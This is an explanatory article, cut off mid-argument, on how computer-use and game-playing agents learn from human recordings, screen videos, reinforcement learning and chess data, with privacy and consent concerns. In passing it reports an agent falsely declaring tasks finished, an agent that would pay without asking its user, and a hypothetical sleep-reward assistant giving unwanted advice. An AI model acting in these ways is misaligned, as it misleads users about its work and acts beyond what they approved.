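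Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 is also on the official list, with a score of 80.7% in July 2026. If Bosworth's assurance about employee data that month covered all the recordings, Meta built a very capable computer-use agent without using them.

OSWorld now has a harder version, OSWorld 2.0. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best full-completion rate listed on Steel.dev is 32.0%, by Muse Spark 1.3, although agents can satisfy more than 75% of the intermediate checks. Long office work is still difficult for agents, mostly because they make a mistake along the way.

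### Copying the procedure instead of the clicks

Copying recorded clicks is unreliable on the web because buttons may move. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes copying the procedure behind the clicks instead. Its system, BrowserBC, turns recordings of people browsing into short written guides.

A language model first cleans the recording by removing misclicks, idle waits, repeated attempts, screen coordinates, login details and personal text. It then divides what remains into meaningful parts, such as finding a product or filling in a form, and notes what the page looked like before and after each part. It uses this to write a "skill card" that explains when the procedure applies, what to do, how to tell that it is working, when to stop and how to recover from common failures.

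A card for booking a meeting room might list these steps in order: set the time, open the list of rooms, pick one that is large enough, and check that the invitation appears in the calendar. It would leave out the budget review and the Save button's position on the screen. BrowserBC merges cards that describe the same procedure and links general cards to their special cases, so that near-duplicates don't build up.

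When an agent gets a new task, the system finds the relevant cards and adds them to the agent's instructions. This does not change the agent's weights, despite the word "cloning" in the paper's title. The agent can ignore the advice if the page looks different. On one set of tasks, agents completed 81.4% when they could deviate from the cards and 77.5% when they were forced to follow them.

That set was WebArena-Hard, 258 tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The cards raised the success rate of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 60.5% to 81.4% and reduced its average number of actions from 31.2 to 22.7. On ClawBench, 152 tasks on live websites, success rose from 32.9% to 68.4%. In a small desktop study, the agent solved 11 of 30 tasks without cards and 17 with them. The remaining failures came from things like file pickers and pop-up dialogs,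 where knowing the procedure was not enough.

These are large gains, but the tests favoured the method. On WebArena-Hard, the cards came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks. On ClawBench, each task received a card matched to it, and the model that wrote the cards could draw on the grading rubric. Jiang and colleagues removed answers and other values specific to the grader so that the agent couldn't copy the solution, but these cards still gave it more help than an agent would usually get from a stranger's browsing history.

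The comparison was also of agents with a card to agents without one. Measuring what the human recording contributes would require a comparison with cards that a model wrote from its own attempts or from a website's help pages. The results did depend on which model wrote the cards. On 30 tasks, cards by Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the success of two agents by 24 and 20 percentage points, while cards that a weaker model wrote from the same recordings hardly helped.

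Jiang and colleagues argue that agents can already operate web pages well enough but lack knowledge of where to go and when they have finished. In one of their examples, a sales report, the card gives instructions for setting the date range, grouping the figures by month and including only completed orders. If they are right, the reason Meta announced for recording people is the less important one. An agent might learn to exclude cancelled orders from seeing just one person do it correctly, whereas learning to use dropdown menus takes many examples.

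That suggests a smaller and more targeted role for human recordings. BrowserBC can write a card from a single successful demonstration, so recording the same routine a thousand times would add little beyond unusual cases and failures. This approach could also reduce the privacy problem, because a company could delete the recording once it had the card. The company would still have to collect the recording, and a model would have to read it to decide what to leave out.

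### Rewarding single actions

Nobody in AgentNet is likely to have clicked the same useless icon 20 times, so cloning the recordings cannot teach an agent what to do after the third click. Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent, a 2026 agent for phones, computers and browsers, first learns by imitation and then uses reinforcement learning to correct such habits. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* calls the first stage of this "action RL", because it scores one action at a time:

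$$r = F\,[\,C\,(a + bQ) - cS - dL\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the action. $F$ is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 otherwise. $C$ measures whether the agent chose the right type of action, such as a click, and $Q$ measures how good the action's details were, such as how close a click was to its target. $S$ penalises wrong actions in sensitive situations, and $L$ penalises repetition. The designers set the weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

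Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and $d$, the weight on repetition, is 0.3. If the right action is to click a link, clicking it earns a reward of 1. Clicking a useless icon for the first time earns 0.5, because a click was the right type of action. Clicking it again earns 0.2. Training then shifts probability from the repeated click towards the link.

The Alibaba team searched the agent's past attempts for six common kinds of error, including choosing the wrong one of two similar icons, stopping before the final Save or Send, and getting stuck in loops. To identify loops, they used a model to tell pointless repetition from sensible exploration in the screenshots. Where past attempts had too few examples, other agents explored the software to create more.

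Success on a test set for loops rose from 72.9% to 82.4%, the largest of the five improvements the report lists. The smallest was 3.8 percentage points, on tasks involving sorting and ranking. The agent also wrote 21.3% less reasoning and took 8.4% more steps.

In one test, the agent had to create an invitation link on Mastodon, a social network. Before this training, it kept clicking an icon for sharing a profile until it ran out of steps. Afterwards, it recognised that it was on the wrong page, looked for another route and found the right settings. From the loop-breaking examples, it had learned to try something else when a few actions had no effect. That lesson applies to almost any software, whereas a recording of somebody creating the link would mainly teach it how to do that on Mastodon.

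Reinforcement learning can also teach actions that people at their own computers have no reason to perform. Qwen-UI-Agent has an action for asking the user, which it should use when information is missing or before it makes a payment. A worker who pays an invoice on her own computer has no user to ask, so a log of her work contains no examples of this action, and an agent that copied her perfectly would pay without asking. The Alibaba team raised the share of rare actions like this one in the training data from about 20% to 40%, and the average reward for them rose from 71.5% to 77.9%. Some of that gain came from other rare actions, such as a long press on a phone screen.

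A second stage scores whole tasks. The agent attempts the same task several times, a program checks each result, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average and the agent learns nothing. Imitation therefore comes first, because the agent must be able to succeed occasionally before this stage can help.

After the second stage, the agent checked its work more often. On one task, it had previously produced an empty chart because it relied on a script that only counted charts. Now it reopened the file, found that a leftover copy of the program would overwrite the chart, and fixed the problem. Across OSWorld tasks, its rate of wrongly declaring success fell by 11.2%.

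Qwen-UI-Agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified with 27 billion parameters, far above the larger OpenCUA-72B. The gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because Qwen-UI-Agent started from a newer model and could also type commands directly to the operating system, as it did in 40.7% of its actions on the benchmark. In one task, it used a short script to combine all the candidate photos into a single image and compared them side by side. An annotator would most likely have opened the photos one by one, and a model trained to imitate the annotator would have learned to do the same.

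It imitated examples produced with AI models rather than recordings of people. Strong models generated tasks, the Alibaba team collected attempts at them, and another model selected the useful parts. Human recordings are therefore no longer necessary for building a good computer-use agent, at least for a company that already has capable models to learn from. Those models may themselves have learned from human recordings, and the report includes no test of whether adding some would help.

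The second stage requires checking results automatically, and Alibaba's agents wrote about 10,000 tasks with programs that do this. Automatic checking works for tasks like creating an invitation link. It works much less well when the engineer marks a bug as urgent, because a program can confirm that the priority changed but not that the bug deserved it. Recordings of people's work probably still add the most for decisions like this.

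## FDM-1 and learning from screen videos without recorded keystrokes

Meta and OpenCUA could train agents only on data from people whose computers ran their recording software. For two decades, though, people have been uploading videos of their screens, including spreadsheet tutorials, coding livestreams and video games. If the worker who booked a meeting room had recorded her screen for a tutorial, viewers would see the list of rooms open and "budget review" appear letter by letter. But the video would contain no log of her clicks and keystrokes, and behaviour cloning needs those actions as well as observations.

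In February 2026 Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, announced FDM-1, a computer-use agent trained on screen videos without recorded keystrokes. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* puts the company's collection at 11 million hours. Recording that much video would cost about $100 million at OpenCUA's rate of roughly $9 an hour. The company also writes that the largest open dataset of computer actions holds less than 20 hours of video. That seems too low, since open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, an open model for labelling gameplay, learned from 267 hours of video with synchronised inputs. Still, the company's collection is about 40,000 times larger than that.

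### Inferring the actions

An inverse dynamics model infers which action someone took from what the screen showed before and after it. If a K appears in a text field, the person almost certainly pressed K. Developers usually train such a model on a comparatively small set of recordings that include the keystrokes. The model can then label any amount of video that lacks them.

OpenAI was the first to train an agent on a large scale from videos without recorded inputs, using the game Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged their inputs. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings, then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet with the inputs the model inferred. A policy trained to imitate the labelled videos could chop down trees and turn the wood into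 a crafting table.

Baker and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item that a player needs on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Proficient players take more than 20 minutes to make one. The agent learned to make one in 2.5% of ten-minute games, whereas an agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. Random play hardly ever fells a tree, because the player has to face it and hold down the attack button for a while. They also penalised the agent when its policy moved too far from the cloned one, because otherwise it could forget skills such as smelting before it got far enough in the game to benefit from them.

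Cloning taught the model skills from videos of players doing all sorts of things. The reward then trained it to use those skills to get a diamond pickaxe, the designers' chosen goal.

### FDM-1's three stages

Standard Intelligence first trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label the 11 million hours of video with actions. It then trained FDM-1 on an unspecified portion of the labelled videos to predict each next action from the earlier frames and actions. The company calls FDM-1 a "forward dynamics model", which usually means a model of how the environment will respond, but FDM-1 is a policy because it predicts what the person will do.

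Labelling is easier than acting, because the labelling model can use frames from after the action:

$$\text{labelling: } p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T) \qquad\quad \text{acting: } \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action at that time, and $T$ is the last frame of the video. Suppose the office worker copies "budget review" from an email and pastes it into the calendar. Nothing on the screen changes when she presses the copy shortcut. A few seconds later, 13 characters appear in the calendar all at once, which shows that she pasted them and so must have copied them earlier. An agent doing the same task has to decide to copy the text before it appears in the calendar.

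The labelling model starts with every action blank. In each of 16 rounds, it estimates probabilities for the remaining blanks and fills in the most certain ones, using the actions already filled in. In the example, it might fill in the paste first. That makes an earlier copy almost certain, and the highlighted words in the email show roughly when it happened.

Standard Intelligence found that typos were extremely common with a simpler method that did not build up the labels in this way. If it is unclear in which of two neighbouring frames she pressed E, a model that labels each frame separately may record the letter twice or leave it out.

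FDM-1 represents each key press with one symbol and each release with another. Mouse movement is harder to represent because the pointer can move any number of pixels between two frames. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, there are 3,839 possible horizontal movements, counting left, right and none. Standard Intelligence splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, divides each part by the size of the screen, and sorts it into one of 49 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and grow exponentially wider for large ones. This lets the model distinguish the tiny movements needed to reach a small button, though it may treat two long movements of slightly different lengths as the same action. That does little harm because the model can correct its aim a thirtieth of a second later. FDM-1 also learns to predict where the next click will land, which helps it move the pointer there.

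OpenCUA reduced each recording to one screenshot per action and discarded the pointer's path. FDM-1 works on video at 30 frames a second, so it can also learn continuous actions such as dragging and shaping a 3D object. Processing video normally takes a lot of computation. Standard Intelligence trained a compressor that fits about 100 minutes of video into a million tokens (the units in which a model takes in data), or between five and six tokens per frame. The Minecraft agent could use only the last six seconds of video, which is too little for a task like preparing accounts, where someone may need a figure they saw half an hour ago.

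### Tests and demonstrations

Standard Intelligence compared training on the inferred labels with training on the contractors' logged actions. It ran each internal test 5,000 times at every stage of training it checked. The model trained on inferred labels did better at hitting targets with the mouse, manipulating buttons and menus, and remembering symbols. It also improved on typing and verbal tests, but more slowly than with contractor data. The company thinks errors in the labels caused the slower improvement.

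An inferred label can't be more accurate than a logged one, so the better results with the mouse must come from the videos themselves, which are far more numerous and probably more varied. Standard Intelligence ended the contractor curve early because training had started to repeat recordings. This is a good argument for using inferred labels when logged data runs out, and the company is considering combining the two.

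FDM-1's more striking results are demonstrations in which it makes a gear in the 3D-modelling program Blender, finds a bug in a mock banking app, and steers a real car around a block in San Francisco through a web page that responds to the arrow keys. The company gives no success rate for any of them. The number of attempts matters a good deal for the gear demonstration, because the company ran it on a virtual machine that it can copy in the middle of a task, which makes it easy to try many continuations from the same point.

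For driving, Standard Intelligence reports that FDM-1 predicted the driver's key (left, right or none) with 50% accuracy before it had learned much from the driving videos. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but a driver going around a block may press nothing for most of the way, so always predicting "no key" could do better than 50%. A more informative comparison is with a model that used the same video compressor but had not trained on internet videos. FDM-1 started with higher accuracy and improved faster, so something it had learned from computer use did carry over to driving. TBPN Digest's *Standard Intelligence trains computer-use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026) summarises an interview in which the company's co-founder Devansh Pandey warns that nobody should trust the system to drive unsupervised.

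The announcement contains no score on OSWorld, so one can't tell whether FDM-1 would do better or worse than OpenCUA at ordinary office work.

### How accurate the labels need to be

Two teams had already trained agents on YouTube tutorials in 2025, and both reported OSWorld scores. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned 39,000 videos into 1.52 million steps in *VideoAgentTrek*. They trained their inverse dynamics model on OpenCUA's raw recordings. One part of the model finds when the presenter acted and identifies the type of action, and another infers where they clicked or what they typed.

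OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote a reason for each step, much as Claude did for OpenCUA, but GPT-5 also had a transcript of what the presenter said in the minute before and after each step. If the office worker mentioned in her tutorial that the projector in one room was broken, GPT-5 could give her actual reason for skipping that room.

The labels were poor. On recordings with known actions, the model found 70% of all actions but only 8% of those in the "press" category, such as hitting a single key, which often leaves little trace on the screen. Human reviewers checked 500 labels for clicks, typing and other actions in new YouTube videos and judged 66% of them correct. If the 70% and 66% figures hold for the whole collection, less than half of the presenters' actions were labeled correctly.

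Training on the videos still helped. A small model that Lu and colleagues trained only on human recordings completed 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of either 20 or 50 steps. When they trained it on the videos first, it completed 14.1% within 20 steps and 15.8% within 50. With half the videos, it completed 13.3% within 50 steps, so the second half added less than the first.

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained an inverse dynamics model on the actions of an automated browser instead of recordings of people. The browser clicked and typed on live web pages and logged about 600,000 steps. From two consecutive screenshots, the model predicts which of six actions, such as clicking, scrolling or typing, happened between them, and predicts the action's details. It was right 91.7% of the time, but the test used more of the automated browsing rather than YouTube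 videos, so the figure isn't comparable to the 66% above. A model that sees only two screenshots can't detect that someone copied text and pasted it later.

They labelled 53,125 videos and trained two small models on them. To isolate the effect of the labels, they also had TongUI, an older system that had scored 72.3% on the accuracy test, label the same videos.

| Model and benchmark | No video training | TongUI's labels | *Watch and Learn*'s labels |
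|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

UI-TARS was already a computer-use agent, and training it on TongUI's labels left it worse than no video training did. Lu and colleagues did gain from labels that were often wrong, probably because they started with a model that could do very little and finished by training it on clean human recordings, which could correct some of what it had learned from the bad labels. Standard Intelligence gives no overall accuracy for its own labels.

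Song and colleagues also gave labelled videos to stronger models as worked examples, without any training. With videos relevant to the task, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 43.9% to 45.5%. The video frames alone did not improve its score, and randomly chosen videos did not improve that of OpenAI's o3. The gains are small, and all the scores are far below those of today's best systems. Those systems may have less to learn from such videos, though neither team tested this.

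### The next action in whatever someone filmed

The company trained FDM-1 by behaviour cloning on the inferred labels, which contain no goal and no score for whether the action worked. Some presenters explain what they are doing, and the training data included transcripts, but most actions have no transcript before them.

The agent's actions therefore depend on the video that precedes its first action. If the video shows somebody halfway through making a gear, the most likely next action is to continue making it, while video of a player deliberately losing a match makes an action that helps lose the match most likely.

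For some products, this is close to what the user wants. TBPN Digest describes a planned tool in which the user starts a repetitive job, presses a key such as Tab, and lets the model carry on for 5, 10 or 60 seconds. The user's first steps serve as the instruction, which works less well if those steps were a mistake. If the office worker has opened the wrong person's calendar and presses Tab, the model may close the calendar or book the room in it, depending on what people in the videos tended to do in similar situations.

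Pandey reasonably counts the mistakes in videos as an advantage, because people visibly correct them and the model can learn to do the same. However, the training objective gives the mistake as much weight as the correction, and Standard Intelligence does not describe a check for wrong steps like the one OpenCUA uses.

The videos are also an unrepresentative sample of what people do at their computers. Someone making a tutorial knows the steps in advance and may have cut the failed takes. Livestreamers rarely install security updates while broadcasting, because restarting the computer would end the stream. An agent trained to imitate livestreams would therefore dismiss almost every update, even though the streamers' reason for doing so doesn't apply to the user or the user's employer.

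To give such a model a goal, designers can add a reward, as OpenAI did in Minecraft, or train the model to follow instructions. Standard Intelligence included the transcripts mainly to prepare the model to follow instructions. But in its 2026 funding announcement, *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company writes that current alignment techniques, meaning methods for getting a model to do what people intend, are "insufficient" for safely steering a model that can learn as well as a human.

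### Permission from the people on screen

In its announcement of FDM-1, Standard Intelligence does not mention permission from the people whose screens it used. According to TBPN Digest, the large collection consists of publicly available internet videos. The company has room for many more in San Francisco, where it built a cluster of 2,400 hard drives to hold 90 million hours of video, according to its article *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage*. It spent less on security there because this was "relatively non-sensitive training data", and acknowledges that it could not have done so with customer data.

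That description is reasonable compared with Meta's recordings. People who upload tutorials have chosen to show them to strangers and could edit them first. Passwords usually appear only as dots, so an inverse dynamics model can't read them from the screen. However, a three-hour livestream may include an email notification or a customer's name in a spreadsheet, and the person who sent the email did not publish anything. Even the uploader only agreed to be watched, which is not obviously the same as agreeing to train an agent that might do the uploader's job. Whether the law requires their agreement is a separate question. The problem is not limited to one company. Lu and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing YouTube videos, including English speech, captions and an age of at most five years, but none concerns the uploader's permission.

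A platform that hosts videos is in a better position to ask for permission, because its users have accounts and settings, but it may make little effort to do so. Malwarebytes' *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* reports that Twitch turned on AI training for its users by default and put the switch near the bottom of a settings page. The article quotes "the AP", apparently the Dutch data-protection authority, as objecting that streams include people's faces, voices and bedrooms, and that once such data are in Amazon's AI systems "they cannot simply be removed".

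The game-clip service Medal gave its users more information. Medal lets players save and share short clips of their games, and InvestGame puts its audience at more than 17 million people a month. In October 2025 it spun out a company, General Intuition, to train agents on the clips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* (2026). GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* reported on the new company's funding in June 2026.

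Medal's software runs on the player's computer, so it can record actions instead of inferring them. In a post about its privacy design, Medal says the app translates key presses into game actions such as "jump" and discards the keys. The app stops recording when the player switches to another window and ignores input that looks like typing, including passwords. Meta's tool recorded keystrokes in email and chat.

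Medal told users that General Intuition's models learn from uploaded clips and the actions and events in them. It said users would get features in return, such as automatic trimming and better captions. It also told them that they owned the data and could opt out at any time without disadvantage, "which will remove all of your past data". This implies that the programme covers clips people uploaded earlier, perhaps just to show a friend a good goal.

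Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training*, a help page that the company updated in October 2026, says that Medal may use users' clips and associated metadata while a setting named "AI Research and Development" is on, and explains how to turn it off. The setting is presumably on by default, since Medal calls this opting out. It used to be two levels down in the privacy menu and now has its own page, which is an improvement. But many of those who left it on may never have known about it, so leaving it on is weak evidence of consent. The setting also applies to an account, so it doesn't protect a teammate whose name or voice is in someone else's clip.

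It is unclear how much the promised removal covers. Medal does not explain what happens to a model already trained on a clip. Medal's *Privacy Requests (DSAR)* says that deleting personal data may require deleting the whole account, and that the company may keep some data for legal, security or fraud-prevention purposes. Medal's privacy policy also allows it to share data derived from the clips for AI development, according to Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat*.

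Even with clear permission to use the clips, it would be uncertain what an agent would learn from them. Medal argues that players' split-second decisions are just what is needed to make driving safer. Players do react quickly to things moving around them, and that skill may well transfer. But a crash in a racing game costs only a few seconds, so players take corners at speeds that would be dangerous in a real car, and they are likely to save clips that look spectacular. A driving agent trained to imitate them would have to learn from some other source how serious a crash is.

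General Intuition may also be planning to pay for recordings. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026), a draft on a preview website, describes a platform called Nerve that would pay people to play particular games while it recorded their video and their keyboard, mouse and controller inputs. If the draft is genuine, those players would know what they were being paid for, and General Intuition could choose the games. But the company would again have to pay each player for data, an expense that free video was supposed to avoid.

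## Online chess games, where a human move and a good move can be compared

Chess records let researchers measure how well an agent copies people separately from how well it plays. The free site Lichess, on which people had played over a billion games by 2020, stores every move and the time the player took over it. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning. A clip from a racing game, by contrast, doesn't show how much better the player could have driven.

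### Copying players of a given strength

Lichess gives each player a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The average is about 1525, and a tenth of players are above 2000. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues used these ratings to build Maia, a set of nine networks trained by behaviour cloning. The first network learned from 12 million games between players rated 1100 to 1199, the next from games between players rated 1200 to 1299, and so on up to 1900 to 1999.

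The researchers tested each network on positions from other games and counted how often its most likely move was the one the person had played. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. At their best, the Maia networks they list matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of human moves. The engine Stockfish matched 33% to 41%, and the best version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched 46%. Each Maia network did best on players close to the level it had trained on.

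Chess sites usually make an engine easier to beat by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, but this doesn't make it play more like a human. The strongest version of Stockfish is generally better than weaker versions at predicting the moves of even a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than that player. Maia doesn't look ahead at all. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a search through possible replies, its match rate with human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search rejected tempting moves that people play.

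Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders. This is useful for someone who wants a practice partner of their own strength that makes human mistakes, and for a coach who wants to know where a pupil is likely to go wrong. Stockfish is more useful for a player who wants to find the best move in a lost game.

Later models copy people more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings into account. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of models on the same 884,049 positions. Maia matched the human move in 51.6% of them, and Maia-2 in 52.0%. Allie, a 2025 model that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text, reached 55.9%, and the paper's own model, Maia-3, reached 57.1%.

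Some of the recent progress comes from giving the model more than the current position. *Otter* (2026), a model that also uses time and the history of the game, matched 55.2% of moves on its own test, compared with 47.6% for a version given only the position. A player who has spent five moves preparing an attack will probably continue it, and the position alone may not reveal the plan. Chess is an easy case for imitation because a chess log contains more of the context than a recording of office work does.

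No model will match close to 100% of human moves, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that move matching also misses the natural variability of human decisions. If 60% of players in a position castle and 40% push a pawn, a model that gives castling a probability of 0.6 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99, though only the first describes the players correctly.

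Researchers have also trained models to imitate individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), training Maia further on one person's games improved the match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 games, while a newer method needs only about 20. Monroe and colleagues mention earlier work that reliably identified players from a few of their games. This is a reason to doubt Meta's plan to protect employees by separating recordings from their names, since a day of clicks and typing may be at least as distinctive as a few games of chess.

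The design behind Maia-3 can also produce a superhuman player. Monroe and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games that Leela had played against itself. The network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The two networks differ in size, but Maia-3 plays like a club player rather than a champion mainly because it learned to predict people's moves instead of Leela's.

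### AlphaGo Zero and the network that copied people

The Google laboratory DeepMind had already made a direct comparison of this kind in the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by starting from random play and using no human games.

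For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of who will win. A search then explores the likely continuations, running 1,600 simulations per move, and produces a better set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. The program plays both sides of the game using the search. Afterwards, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

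where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost. (There is also a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large.) The sum is the behaviour cloning objective again, with the moves that the search preferred in place of a person's. The network learns to choose at a glance what it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from this better network and finds better moves still.

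For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves from the Go server KGS. On professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves. The self-taught network of the same size predicted only 49.0% after three days of training, yet it was much the better player, and had beaten the human-trained one within the first 24 hours. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because the human-trained network learned from amateurs. (On other games from KGS, it predicted 60.4% of moves.)

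A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. DeepMind then rated it against earlier versions, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Human games used in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes, at the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes, at the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | 5,185 |

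AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. The larger network still predicted 51.3% of professional moves, more than the smaller one, because a strong player and a professional often choose the same move. The moves on which they differ probably account for most of the difference in strength.

Silver and colleagues suggest that human data "may impose a ceiling" on what a system can learn. Their results show this for a system that only imitates. AlphaGo Master started with human data and still beat top professionals 60–0 online, so the results don't show that starting this way does lasting harm. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, but Master also used hand-designed features that Zero lacked, so the human games may not be why Master lost.

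### How a copier can beat the people it copies

Imitation can sometimes produce an agent better than any of the people it learned from, because people make different mistakes. Suppose three chess players often face the same position, and a policy learns equally from all of them. Each player sometimes finds the good move and otherwise makes a characteristic error:

| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Cloned policy |
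|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Hasty check | 70% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Knight retreat | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Pawn push | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |

If the policy samples its moves according to these probabilities, it plays the good move 40% of the time, which is the average of the three players and worse than player C. If it always plays the most likely move, it plays the good move every time, although no player plays it more than half the time. This happens because the errors split the remaining 60%, so each error is less likely than the good move.

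Now suppose that A and B make the same mistake, grabbing a poisoned pawn where they previously gave a check or retreated the knight. Each player is as accurate as before, but the policy now gives the pawn grab a probability of (70 + 60)/3, or about 43%, more than the good move's 40%. A policy that always plays the most likely move will therefore grab the pawn every time and do worse than even player A.

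In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved the general version of the first result. If all the players contribute equally, a policy that samples moves in proportion to how often the players made them earns the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. To beat the best player, the policy has to favour likely moves more strongly than the players did. Designers control this with a setting called temperature, which is 1 for sampling in proportion and close to 0 for always taking the most likely move.

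One study trained separate networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to 0, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a level of about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not play above that level.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that choosing the most popular move avoids blunders that only a few players make.

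Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed to surpass its players because their moves were less varied. In common positions, players in the data set that went up to 1500 did agree with each other more, so voting had fewer individual errors to remove. Another possible explanation is that a network of this kind could not play much better than 1500. All three networks ended up at a similar strength. They saw only a written list of moves, never the board, and lost the game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

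Zhang and colleagues say their results show errors being removed and offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors "skill denoising" in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill selection, where a model relies on different people for different problems, and skill generalisation, where it combines what people know to solve problems none of them could. All three require some of the people to know at least part of the answer.

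Voting helps an agent at work less when its users tend to make the same mistakes. Users are unlikely to all make the same misclick, so an agent can easily learn to avoid it. But most users in the earlier example dismissed the security update, because convenience pushes people in the same direction, as it does when most drivers go slightly over the speed limit. When people share a habit like this, more recordings of the same kind of people only make the agent more certain of the wrong action.

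### Learning from experience instead

In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the essay "The Era of Experience" that AI should rely much less on human data. According to Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they wrote that what AI can learn from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in important fields, including mathematics and coding. They think agents should instead learn by acting in the world over long periods. The rewards should come from measured consequences, so that an agent can discover a good action that a human judge would have rejected in advance.

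One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that AlphaProof learned briefly from human proofs, then generated over 100 million more proof steps itself, and outperformed systems trained only on human data. Silver has since co-founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The company is worth $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

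AlphaProof supports the claim that agents should go beyond human data, but like AlphaGo Master, it started from human data. Go and formal mathematics are also unusually well suited to learning from experience. An agent can play millions of games without hurting anyone, and the rules determine who has won. Silver and Sutton also want to apply the approach to things like a health assistant that monitors sleep and adjusts its advice. That assistant would need a reward, and hours slept is an obvious candidate. But an agent that maximised hours slept might advise a new parent to get more sleep by moving into a hotel, which is not what most parents want.

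Imitation offers some protection against this sort of result. People who look after a baby rarely move into a hotel, so an agent that copies them will rarely suggest it. The agent's behaviour is also easier to anticipate because it resembles what colleagues and users have seen before. McIlroy-Young and colleagues make a related argument for human-like AI in general, which is that people may struggle to learn from systems that approach problems very differently, and that following such systems may even be dangerous.

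### Keeping a trained agent close to human behaviour

A designer might hope to get the benefits of both methods by first training a policy to imitate people and then using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitative policy. OpenAI used such a penalty to keep its Minecraft agent from forgetting what it had learned from videos. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

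$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the imitative policy and $\pi$ is the new one. If $\beta$ takes an action one time in a thousand and $\pi$ always takes it, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. If $\beta$ never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. So a limit on the divergence seems to guarantee that an agent will almost never do something terrible that people would never do.

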